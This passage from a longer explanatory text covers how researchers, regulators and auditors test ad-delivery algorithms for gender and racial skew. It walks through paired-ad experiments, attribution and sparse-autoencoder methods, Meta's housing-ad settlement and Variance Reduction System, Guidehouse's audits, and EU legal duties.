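Then they made the pictures 98% transparent. On a phone, each picture now looked like a blank white square, but the file still contained the image. When all US adults were eligible to see the ads, the audience was about 60% men for ads with hidden "male" pictures and about 45% men for ads with hidden "female" pictures, almost the same as with visible pictures. Viewers couldn't see the hidden pictures, so their reactions to them couldn't have caused the difference. A program at Facebook must have been classifying the image files and using the result to predict who would be interested.

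The researchers had no access to the code, so it is impressive that they identified one component and showed that it affected delivery. They couldn't show how the classifier worked, or whether anybody at Facebook knew that it was sending job ads to one sex.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Facebook could have answered that few women are qualified lumberjacks. US law lets employers take qualifications into account when they advertise a job, so a gender gap that reflects differences in qualifications may be legal.

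In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) ruled out differences in qualifications as an explanation by pairing jobs that need the same skills at employers with different gender ratios. Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. A platform that considered only qualifications would show both ads to the same mix of men and women. In February 2021 the researchers ran ads for three such pairs on Facebook and on LinkedIn, each with three separate audiences.

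| Job | Employer or trade with fewer women | Employer or trade with more women | Facebook runs with a significant gap | LinkedIn runs with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Car dealers (18%) | Jewellers (62%) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

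In the driver and engineer tests, Facebook's gaps matched the existing workforces, with more women seeing the ads for Instacart and Netflix.

The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to apply. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. So the advertiser's choice of goal accounted for only part of the skew.

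### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a researcher runs two ads for the warehouse job, one with a picture of the staff and one with a picture of a forklift. Each ad is shown 5,000 times. Women receive 55% of the showings for the staff ad and 45% for the forklift ad.

If delivery made no distinction, both shares would be about 50% and would differ only by luck. The standard error measures how big such lucky differences usually are:

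√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point

A gap of more than about two standard errors is statistically significant by the usual test. This gap is ten standard errors, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

The formula treats every showing as an independent coin toss, but some people see the same ad several times. If everyone saw it four times, the 5,000 showings went to only 1,250 people and the standard error doubles to 2 points. A researcher can't fully check this because only the platform knows who saw each ad, so, as Imana and colleagues write, "only it can verify independence".

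A platform also learns while an ad is running. If the first few clicks on the forklift ad happen to come from men, the system may show it to more men, and those clicks then affect thousands of later showings. Suppose such accidents typically move each ad's share of women by 3 points up or down. The standard error of the gap is then about 4.7 points, and a 10-point gap is only just significant. More showings would hardly help, because they would all depend on the same early clicks. Repeating the test on three fresh audiences would reduce the standard error to 2.7 points.

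With nine tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so the single positive result on LinkedIn means little. The negative results aren't conclusive either. In one LinkedIn run, 54% of the showings of the Instacart ad went to women, compared with 49% for Domino's, a gap in the direction a biased system would produce. The researchers could infer the viewer's sex for fewer than 500 showings of each ad, so the standard error was over 3 points and the gap could have been chance. With 5,000 showings each, the same gap would have been significant. LinkedIn probably had no skew as large as Facebook's, but it may have had a small one.

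### Newer tests

Meta has since changed how it delivers housing, job and credit ads in the United States, partly under a legal settlement and partly by choice, so the US figures for those ads are out of date. The change didn't cover education ads, which Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested between April 2023 and April 2024 in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024).

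The researchers paired for-profit colleges, which have a larger share of Black students, with public universities that were similarly easy to get into and also taught online. The ads had matching text and no faces. In all six tests, a higher share of the people who saw the for-profit college's ad were Black, and in five the gap was significant. When the researchers used pictures from the colleges' real ads, the gaps grew, and in one pair the gap rose from 7 points to 11. They also tested colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one of those tests, 52% of the people who saw an ad for DeVry University were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State.

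Two colleges can never be as alike as two versions of one ad. Some people may have recognized only one college's name, and the links led to different websites. The researchers reduced this problem by advertising far from the colleges, but they couldn't eliminate it.

Outside the United States, the campaign group Global Witness tested job ads in six countries, including the Netherlands, France and India. It found that Facebook still showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. Regulators took these tests seriously, and in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm had reinforced gender stereotypes (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, 2025). A French watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October,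 but Meta rejected it (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

None of this explained the cause. Global Witness wrote in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* that it had asked Facebook in 2021 to explain an earlier UK result, and that Facebook hadn't done so.

Two studies from 2026 looked at real campaigns, which makes their results more realistic but the causes harder to separate. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks, a campaign that told Google to get as many clicks as possible reached an audience that was 55.0% men, counting only people whose sex Google had guessed. The audience of a second campaign, meant to get people to use the agency's website, was 48.6% men.

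Men had clicked more often in the first campaign, so one would expect a system designed to get clicks to favour them. Corpus and Koenecke considered this a likely explanation but said they couldn't isolate the cause. They then spent the same amount on men and on women through separate campaigns. The share of men fell only to 52.2%, because showing an ad to a woman cost more. Ali and colleagues had found a similar price effect on Facebook six years earlier.

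*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) studied over 110,000 ads that ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European elections. None of the ads in its main analysis targeted users by gender. After adjusting for the ads' content, the ages they targeted, the country and other factors, the paper found that the share of men minus the share of women in the audience was 6.2 points higher for ads from populist parties. That is about three extra men in every hundred viewers, or 53% men instead of 50%.

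With so many ads, the result is very unlikely to be luck. But nobody paired these ads, and researchers can adjust statistically only for what they can record. For example, if populist parties more often uploaded lists of existing supporters, and most of those supporters were men, their ads would have reached more men whatever the model predicted.

Outsiders can properly test a single component when the platform lets them turn it on and off. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same ads with and without the system that Meta introduced under its housing settlement. Advertisers turn that system on by declaring that an ad is about housing, jobs or credit. They can't turn the click model or the image classifier on or off.

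### Removing part of a model

Engineers inside the company can switch off whatever they like. Removing a part of a model and measuring what changes is known as ablation.

An engineer can blank a feature in the running model, which shows how much today's predictions depend on it. The engineer can also train a new model without the feature, which shows what the company would lose by giving it up. The results can be very different. In the earlier example of a model whose only inputs were two copies of one feature, losing a copy halved every prediction until someone retrained the model. An investigator who wants to explain why a woman saw a certain ad last week has to blank the feature in last week's model, while a manager deciding whether to stop collecting some data needs a model retrained without that data.

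Blanking can also produce rows that make no sense. If an engineer sets "clicks in the past month" to zero for someone who clicked five times in the past week, the model has to score a person who can't exist. It has never trained on such a person, so the result may reveal little about how it scores real people.

Testing a feature by retraining is slow because two training runs give different models even when nothing has changed, so engineers have to repeat the runs. Suppose a model's accuracy score typically varies by 0.05% between runs, and removing a feature lowers it by 0.05%. By the standard formula, an engineer needs about 16 runs with the feature and 16 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If each run takes three and a half hours, as one did with Baidu's faster software, the 32 runs take 112 hours of computing.

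### Dividing one prediction among its features

Attribution methods are meant to explain a single prediction by giving each feature a share of it. Suppose a model predicts 10 clicks per thousand showings when it has no information about a person. It adds 5 if it is evening and 20 if the person has clicked on ads recently. Either of two features is enough to add the 20: clicks in the past week or clicks in the past month. For someone who clicked recently and is online in the evening, the prediction is 35, and an attribution method has to divide the extra 25 among the three features.

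One way to measure a feature's contribution to a prediction is to remove it from the complete row and see how far the prediction falls. Another is to add each feature alone to an empty row. A feature's Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is its average effect on the prediction when the features are added in every possible order.

| Feature | Taken out of the full row | Added to an empty row | Average over every order |
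|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clicks in the past week | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Clicks in the past month | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 5 | 45 | 25 |

Two engineers can test the same prediction of the same model, make no mistakes, and still disagree about how much the time of day mattered. The one who removes features will conclude that it mattered most, while the one who adds them will conclude that it mattered least.

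Shapley values at least add up to the right total, but calculating them exactly requires checking every combination of features. Three features have 8 combinations, while 1,000 have about 10³⁰¹. Programs therefore check only a small sample, so their results are estimates that can vary between runs.

Disagreements like this are common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, and 84% said they had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers called for a principled way to tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

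*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead describes how to train the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. An engineer can set how much agreement to aim for. Training this way would reduce the confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. For instance, if both blank one feature at a time, both will miss the importance of recent clicks in the example above.

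This matters to anyone who wants to require companies to explain individual ads. A company could calculate several honest explanations for the same ad and give the person whichever sounded least intrusive. In the example, it could truthfully tell her that she saw the ad because it was evening.

### Models that people can read

Instead of explaining a complicated model afterwards, a company could use one that is simple enough to read. The best-known candidates are generalized additive models, which work out a score by adding up one curve for each feature:

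score = g₁(hour of day) + g₂(days since last visit) + g₃(clicks in the past week) + …

Each g is a curve that an engineer can draw. The curve for the hour of day, for example, might rise until nine in the evening and then fall. This model is more flexible than basic logistic regression, which requires a straight line for each numerical feature, but an engineer can still read each feature's contribution directly from its curve.

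Google researchers applied generalized additive models to ranking in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models* (2020). They wrote that most earlier work on explaining rankings had started from an existing model that nobody could read, and that few people had tried to build a ranking model in which every component was understandable.

The usual objection to readable recommendation models is accuracy. According to *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), they often predict less well than models free to learn whatever representation works best. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature, so it would miss the effect of combinations such as the ad's language and the reader's.

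Researchers have made additive models more accurate by adding terms for pairs of features. But each pair term is a surface that somebody has to look at, and there can be hundreds of thousands of them, so adding them makes the model harder to read. How much accuracy a company would give up for a more readable model is a business question, and ads teams value even tiny gains.

Even without the pairs, there are too many curves to inspect. A typical release candidate for the Meta model described earlier used about 1,500 features. At a minute per curve, an engineer would need 25 hours to look through them all, and a company that updates its model every hour would have produced 25 new versions by then. Some curves would also be misleading. If two features are nearly identical, one curve may rise while the other falls, so that they mostly cancel out and neither means much alone. An ad's identity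 has no curve, only a long table with one number for each ad.

A company could keep its complicated model and train a readable one to imitate it. The Google researchers mention earlier work that did this for a ranking model. If the imitation put two ads in the same order as the original 95% of the time, it would be a good summary of the model's general behavior. But the other 5% would probably be cases where features combine in unusual ways, and a person's complaint may well involve one of those cases.

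Rennings and colleagues built a set of diagnostic cases to find weaknesses in search systems. The cases check whether a system obeys rules that any good ranking should follow. An ads company could write similar rules, for example that translating an ad into a language the viewer can't read should never raise its score. Such checks give part of the model something close to a specification, and the company can rerun them on every new version, though they don't explain why the model behaves as it does.

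### Looking for patterns inside a network

Attribution shows which inputs mattered but not what the network did with them. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* makes this criticism and describes the embeddings inside common recommendation models as still largely opaque.

One reason embeddings are so hard to read is that a network can store more patterns in a list than the list has numbers. Suppose each ad's embedding has only two numbers, but the network has to represent three subjects. It might use these:

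| Subject | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Travel | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first number is the same for cooking and travel, so an engineer looking only at that number can tell only that the ad isn't about sport. To test for a subject, the engineer multiplies each of the ad's two numbers by the subject's corresponding number and adds the results. A cooking ad scores 1 for cooking and about −0.5 for both sport and travel. Setting negative scores to zero leaves cooking as the only subject.

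In a real network nobody knows the subjects in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns them from the embeddings. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) sets out how one works on a recommendation model:

1. It takes an embedding *x* and calculates a score for each of a large number of units, usually many more than *x* has numbers.
2. It turns negative scores into zero, keeps the *K* highest and sets the rest to zero as well.
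3. It tries to rebuild *x* from the few scores that are left.
4. Training adjusts the units to make the rebuilt version as close to *x* as possible.

Only a few units can be active for any one item, so each unit tends to specialise. An engineer can then list the items that activate a unit most strongly and give the unit a name, such as "cooking".

The name is only a guess. The unit may actually respond to photographs of food, and to restaurants only as a result. An engineer can test the guess by turning the unit up or down and seeing whether the recommendations change as the name suggests. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) applies this idea to popularity bias, the tendency of recommendation systems to favour items that are already popular. Its method is to find the units connected with popularity and adjust them. Adjusting a unit gives better evidence than its name alone because it tests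 what the unit does.

An engineer also needs to know how much of the model the units fail to capture. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) describes a direct test for models that predict the next item a person will choose. The researchers replaced the output of one layer with the version rebuilt by the autoencoder, ran the rest of the model as usual, and measured how much worse its recommendations became. If a model's top ten suggestions included the right item 20% of the time before the swap and 18% after, a tenth of its successes depended on information the units didn't capture.

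Allowing more units to be active makes the rebuilt version more accurate but each unit harder to interpret. Engineers have to balance the two, as they do with readable models, but here the live model keeps its full accuracy because the autoencoder is needed only for inspection.

These papers study recommendation models, and ads models would be harder to inspect in at least two ways. First, a person can see that the films in a list are all westerns, but a unit that responds to a mix of logged events from other companies' apps may have no obvious theme. Second, the units are specific to one set of weights, so after a full retraining the engineer might have to learn and name them all again.

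### One ad, tested both ways

The two kinds of test are most useful together. In the warehouse example, a researcher outside the company found a 10-point gap between the ad with the staff picture and the ad with the forklift. An engineer inside could take the log of those auctions, give the forklift ad the staff ad's picture scores, and work out who would have won each auction. If the gap fell to 2 points, most of it would have come through the model's use of the picture. The engineer might trace the rest to the bids the platform placed for the advertiser.

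We still don't know whether the model's prediction was right. Women may really be less interested in the forklift ad, or the model may have learned a stereotype from old data and never shown women enough such ads to correct it. We can't tell which from the log, because it contains few women who saw the ad, and those are the ones the model scored as most likely to click.

The company could find out whether women click on the forklift ad less often than men by showing it to people chosen at random. If 1% of men and 0.8% of women click, the company would need to show the ad about 35,000 times to each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If women click as often as men, the model's low scores for women are wrong and engineers should correct them. If women do click less, the scores are accurate, and somebody has to decide whether to use them in choosing who sees a job ad.

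All this work would explain one pair of ads on one version of one model. The next pair might reach different audiences because of the budget, as in Ali and colleagues' first test, or because of a feature from another team's pipeline. A search through the ranking model's units wouldn't find either cause. An outside researcher would see the gap in both cases but would have to buy more ads to tell which cause produced it, and Imana and colleagues needed several months and nearly $5,000 to test three pairs of jobs.

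## Legal and audit records: who answers for the system

Suppose a woman who never saw the warehouse's ad for a forklift job complains that the platform hid the job from her. The team that built the image classifier can reply that the classifier only labels pictures. The click model's team can say it only trained on those labels and a log of what people did, and the auction team can say it only ranked the scores it received. The warehouse can say it chose none of this. Each can truthfully point to someone else who contributed.

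This is the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes the idea from a 1996 essay by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the paper. Her essay described three other barriers to accountability: developers can treat a harmful error as a bug, which everyone expects software to have; people can blame the computer; and companies can own software without being liable for what it does. Meta treated a loss to advertisers as a bug when it attributed its 2023 overspending fault to a "technical issue".

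Answering for a result is different from being able to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blame and causation. An airline that loses a suitcase has to compensate the passenger even if it never learns where the suitcase went. An engineer who traced the forklift ad's audience to a picture score could explain the gap and still have no authority to close it. So a company can be made to answer for a model that none of its engineers can explain, provided that someone can say what the model has to achieve and check whether it has done so.

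### A lawsuit over housing ads

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over discriminatory housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, this was the department's first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged that Meta let advertisers pick audiences by characteristics such as race and sex, and that two of Meta's algorithms also relied on such characteristics. One algorithm found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and the other decided which eligible people saw a housing ad.

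The department accused Meta of intentionally classifying people by these characteristics, and separately of running algorithms that affected groups differently. The second accusation is easier to support without understanding the model, because figures on who saw the ads are evidence of the effect. The case was settled, so the court never ruled on either accusation.

Meta agreed to stop using the tool that found similar people and to build a system that would even out the delivery of housing ads. If the department found the new system inadequate, the lawsuit would resume. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. The required changes mattered far more than the penalty, which Meta's advertising business earns in about 18 seconds at its 2025 rate.

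### How the correction works

Meta called its new system the Variance Reduction System. Meta's 2023 paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a "post-processing method", meaning that it adjusts the output of the existing models. Meta didn't have to work out why those models favoured some groups.

The system compares two mixes of people. The first comes from the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Meta adds up all the ads these people saw in that time and calculates the share that went to each group, so a person who scrolls all day counts for more than one who visits once a week. The second is the mix of people who were shown this particular ad. Here is an invented example for a flat to rent:

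| Group | Share of all ads shown to the eligible audience | Share of this ad's showings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| White | 55% | 49% | 6 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The settlement's measure, called variance, is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

In this case the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the showings would have to move from one group to another to make the two mixes match. Meta calculates variance separately for sex and race. It uses the sex that people enter in their profiles. It has no record of their race, so it estimates race from their surname and neighbourhood, and adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals.

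When the variance is too high, the system uses a second learned model, described by Imana and colleagues, to raise or lower the advertiser's bid for each person who might see the ad. This model receives the latest variance and an embedding of the person, but not the person's race or sex. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used race or sex directly.

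Suppose the flat's owner bids $1.00 a click and the ads model gives a certain man a 1.8% chance of clicking. Showing him the ad is worth 1.8 cents, so it loses to a rival ad worth 2.0 cents. If too few men have seen the ad, the system might multiply the bid by 1.2, which raises the ad's value to 2.16 cents and lets it win. The system can do this without anyone checking whether 1.8% was a fair estimate. Under the simple second-price rule described earlier, the owner pays $1.11 a click, which is more than the original bid.

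Meta's correction keeps measuring the result, so it can adapt when the underlying model changes, unlike the earlier correction that multiplied every score by two-thirds. If engineers retrain the ads model and its skew disappears, the measured variance will change and the correction will adjust the bids.

### Targets and the outside reviewer

In January 2023, Meta and the government agreed on targets for the share of housing ads whose variance must be no more than 10%, and the share whose variance must be no more than 5%. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, a court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026.

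A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department approved the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024, when Meta met all eight targets:

| Variance | Target, ads with 300 or more showings | Reported | Target, ads with over 1,000 showings | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
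| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The margins were narrower in late 2023. In an earlier report, Guidehouse found that 81.3% of ads with at least 300 showings met the 10% limit for race, barely above the target.

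Guidehouse received totals for each ad, calculated the variance itself and got exactly the same results as Meta. That is good evidence that Meta applied the formula correctly, but not that the totals were right. Guidehouse had no data on individual showings from the period, so it created ten days of artificial data to test Meta's sampling, race estimates and sums. This test would probably have caught a mistake in the sums, but not a mistake in how the live system counted showings.

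Some results also depended on choices that Guidehouse accepted. Meta assigned a person to a race if the estimated probability was at least 50%, and Guidehouse found that changing this threshold changed how many ads met the limits. Meta told Guidehouse that it had chosen the threshold while working with the Justice Department. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable because researchers and regulators commonly use it.

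Meta normally measured each eligible audience from a sample of 6,000 people, but some samples were as small as 385. By the standard formula, a sample of 4,500 has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, while one of 385 has a margin of 5 points, as large as the stricter variance limit. Guidehouse calculated how much the small samples could have made Meta's results look better than they were, and found that Meta would have met its targets anyway.

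### An independent test

Imana and colleagues, who had previously tested ad delivery with paired ads, examined the settlement's terms and the system. Their first criticism was that variance is based on how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance for sex.

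They also objected that the targets count every ad equally, no matter how often it is shown. Meta could meet the race target while leaving 19% of ads uncorrected. The researchers examined how much this might matter using almost 33,000 political ads, which were shown 1.3 billion times in total. A random 19% of the ads accounted for 19% of the showings, but the 19% shown most often accounted for 79%. Housing ads may follow a different pattern. The researchers didn't claim that Meta had exempted the big campaigns, but they recommended that the reviewer check.

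Then they bought ads and ran each one twice, with and without the housing declaration that turns the correction on. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service rather than housing, because running a housing ad without the declaration would have broken Meta's rules. Each ad had a one-day budget of $20. There were 36 pairs, half testing for race and half for sex.

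In all 18 pairs, variance by race was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the corrected variance was below 5%. There was less variance by sex to correct, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 uncorrected ads.

These figures make the system look somewhat better than the test can prove. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible mix, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected ads, and those audiences are bound to be fairly close to their own average. The test does show that the correction gave very different ads similar audiences, as it should when they have the same eligible audience. But the ads averaged only about 1,500 showings each, so the test couldn't show whether Meta treated large campaigns differently.

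On average, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, the system made delivery more equal while showing the ad less often to both groups in the comparison. The settlement allowed this, and Guidehouse received no information about costs.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it had no agreed targets. The researchers ran the hair product ad again under those labels. Its audience was about 43% to 44% Black when it was declared as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% Black when it was declared as a job or credit ad, close to the 60% to 65% it got with no correction. This was a single ad with three audiences, so it is weak evidence about the millions of real job ads, but it suggests that the legal targets accounted for much of the correction in housing ads.

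The researchers then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For the same money, the split campaigns generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. An ordinary landlord couldn't do this because Meta doesn't let US advertisers target housing ads by demographic group, but Meta could do it for them using its own estimates. Splitting the budget equally doesn't guarantee that the ad is shown equally to each group, since some groups cost more to reach, but anyone can understand how it works, unlike a second model that adjusts bids from an embedding.

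### After the deadline

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's page *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last revised in December 2024. Corpus and Koenecke described the correction as a working system in a paper for a conference held the week oversight was due to end. It isn't clear whether Meta has kept it running in the same form since. Unless the court extended the deadline, the settlement no longer gives anyone outside Meta a right to the figures, and outsiders would have to buy paired ads to find out.

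A newer settlement gives its auditor more power. In August 2026 a federal judge approved an agreement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement isn't about ads, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. An independent auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to talk to the states' attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The states also have a say in choosing the auditor, which must publish summaries of its reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026).

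Meta expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, or more if other companies accept similar terms. It also now has a legal duty to build and test a model to identify users under 13 and to report every year on the accounts it removes. Commissioner Bedoya had criticised companies whose age estimates conveniently stopped at 13.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies special rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not anyone has sued them. Article 34 requires them to assess every year whether their services create serious risks, for example to fundamental rights or to children, and how their systems for choosing ads contribute to those risks.

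Under Article 37, an independent auditor must check the platform's compliance at least once a year. The platform pays the auditor, as Meta paid Guidehouse, but must also give it access to all relevant data and premises. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited Instagram. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a separate test of Instagram's compliance data, cites the firm's report. An auditor with this access could test things that Guidehouse couldn't, such as whether the logs of showings are complete. Whether it does depends on how much of the audit budget is spent examining systems rather than reading the platform's descriptions of them.

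Article 39 requires a public archive of ads. For each ad, the platform must show who paid for it, when it ran, the main criteria for choosing its audience and how many people it reached. The archive doesn't have to include the model's scores, the rival bids or the sex and race of the people who saw the ad. A researcher who looked up the warehouse's two ads could confirm that both were open to all adults but might not be able to tell that their audiences differed.

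Article 40 lets approved academics request more data to study serious risks. It also lets regulators order a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. This is the closest European law comes to requiring that somebody understand an ads model. A company could comply by accurately describing how it trains the network, what goes in and which tests each version has to pass, but that description wouldn't show why the forklift ad reached mostly men.

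Article 15 of the Digital Markets Act also requires companies designated as gatekeepers, including Alphabet and Meta, to give the European Commission an independently audited description of how they profile consumers, and to update it at least once a year. To write it accurately, a company has to know which data each profile uses and where the data came from. Facebook's engineers said in 2021 that they couldn't adequately explain how their systems used data. An auditor could check a few claims directly by picking a feature and asking to see every source that feeds it.

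Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $12 billion for Meta on its 2025 figures. The Commission issued its first fine in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for faults in X's ad archive and for obstructing researchers. A regulator can establish such faults without knowing how the platform's models work. It is much harder to prove that a platform underestimated the risks from its choice of ads.

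The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses that carry extra duties, such as keeping logs and providing for human oversight. The list doesn't cover ad ranking in general, but it does cover recruitment, including systems intended to place targeted job ads. The same model might therefore be a high-risk system when it decides who sees the forklift ad, though it wouldn't be when it decides who sees an ad for shoes. The Act's wording doesn't settle the question. A platform could argue that it intended the model for ads of every kind, and a regulator could reply that the platform offers job advertising as a service.

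### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have sometimes gone further and made companies destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The commission alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face embeddings it had made without consent, and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

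Deleting the model removes any trace of the data in its weights and takes away what the company gained by breaking the law. But Everalbum's models were separate products that the company could identify and remove, which is harder to do with an ads model.

Suppose a regulator decides that a social network unlawfully collected visits to fertility clinics for 90 days, and orders it to delete every model trained on them. The network updates its main ads model every hour from the last saved copy. Over those 90 days it produced 2,160 versions, and every version since then descends from them. To obey, the network would have to answer several questions:

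- Which logs, tables and failed experiments hold the visits, or features computed from them?
- Which models trained on any of those tables?
- Which later models started from a saved copy of one of those models?
- Which smaller models learned to match the predictions of an affected teacher model?
- Which other teams use an affected model's scores as a feature?

Data lineage could answer the first two questions if it covers training jobs as well as tables. Answering the others requires a record of which models were derived from which. A company needs that record to show that even one of its current models is clean. It can also use the record to find a clean saved copy and retrain from it, as it would after an attack with fake clicks.

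The regulator could order the company to delete everything it can't prove clean. That would give the company a strong reason to keep better records, but might also shut down most of its advertising, on which thousands of small businesses rely. Accepting the company's best guess would reward it for not knowing. As a compromise, the regulator could set a deadline for retraining from clean data, let the old model run until then, and have an auditor check the new training log for planted test records.

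### Owners, reviews and logs

A fine or an order is addressed to a company, but someone inside has to act on it. Because many people work on each model, the usual solution is to give it a named owner. Zinkevich recommended owners for groups of features too. A model's owner doesn't have to be able to explain every score, but must know whom to ask and receive the alarms. The owner also needs the authority to stop a launch, because otherwise they could be blamed for problems they had no power to prevent.

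Even so, the owners of individual components can miss a problem with the whole system. In the warehouse example, the classifier, the click model and the auction could each have a conscientious owner and work as intended. Nobody would be answerable for the gap between the numbers of men and women who see job ads unless the company also made someone responsible for it. The housing settlement had this effect, because someone at Meta had to keep the variance below its limits, whichever component had raised it.

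Launch reviews let people outside the engineering team object to a change. They can have real effects, as at the company whose ads manager described dropping features for legal and privacy reasons. A change log records what was launched, when, and who approved it. The log is more useful if the engineer must also write down the expected effect before the test. The same rule can cover changes an AI agent proposes, with the engineer who approved the change as its owner.

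Some companies also score their own precautions. In 2017 Eric Breck and four colleagues at Google, including Sculley, published the *ML Test Score*, a list of 28 tests in four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One test is whether a team gets a warning when another team changes something its model depends on, which would have helped when x2 doubled. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with 6, 6, 5 and 1 scores 1 and can't make up for poor monitoring with excellent data checks. Breck and his colleagues tried the list on 36 systems at Google. A high score shows that a team would notice many faults, but not that the model treats people fairly.

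*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) addresses that question by proposing that a company's own staff audit a system before it launches. The auditors first decide what harm the system might do and map everyone who worked on it or could be affected. They then collect the documents, test the system, and weigh the risks they find against the company's stated principles. Mapping the people involved responds directly to the problem of many hands by recording who did what before anyone has a reason to deny it.

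Internal auditors can read the logs and blank out features, which outsiders can't do. But they work for the company, which can ignore their findings or keep them secret. Raji and colleagues illustrated their method for internal audits with imaginary cases, so their paper isn't evidence that such audits change what companies launch.

### Harms outside the limits

The housing settlement is the best evidence that a limit on outcomes can work on a model nobody can explain. Meta never had to say why its system had favoured some groups, and outside testers still found a large reduction in racial skew. The limit applied to every new version of the model, so hourly updates didn't make it obsolete, whereas an explanation of the 2022 model would have been out of date before Guidehouse finished its first report.

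But the targets measure only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, while the government's complaint listed seven characteristics: race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. If the model learned to show fewer ads for flats to parents of young children, every figure in Guidehouse's table could stay the same. Corpus and Koenecke add that a public agency may want to reach some other group, such as Spanish speakers, or to match the local population instead of Meta's users, but the system doesn't let it choose either goal.

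Measuring sex and race separately leaves another gap. Suppose the eligible audience for a flat consists of equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and 100 showings go to them like this:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| White | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

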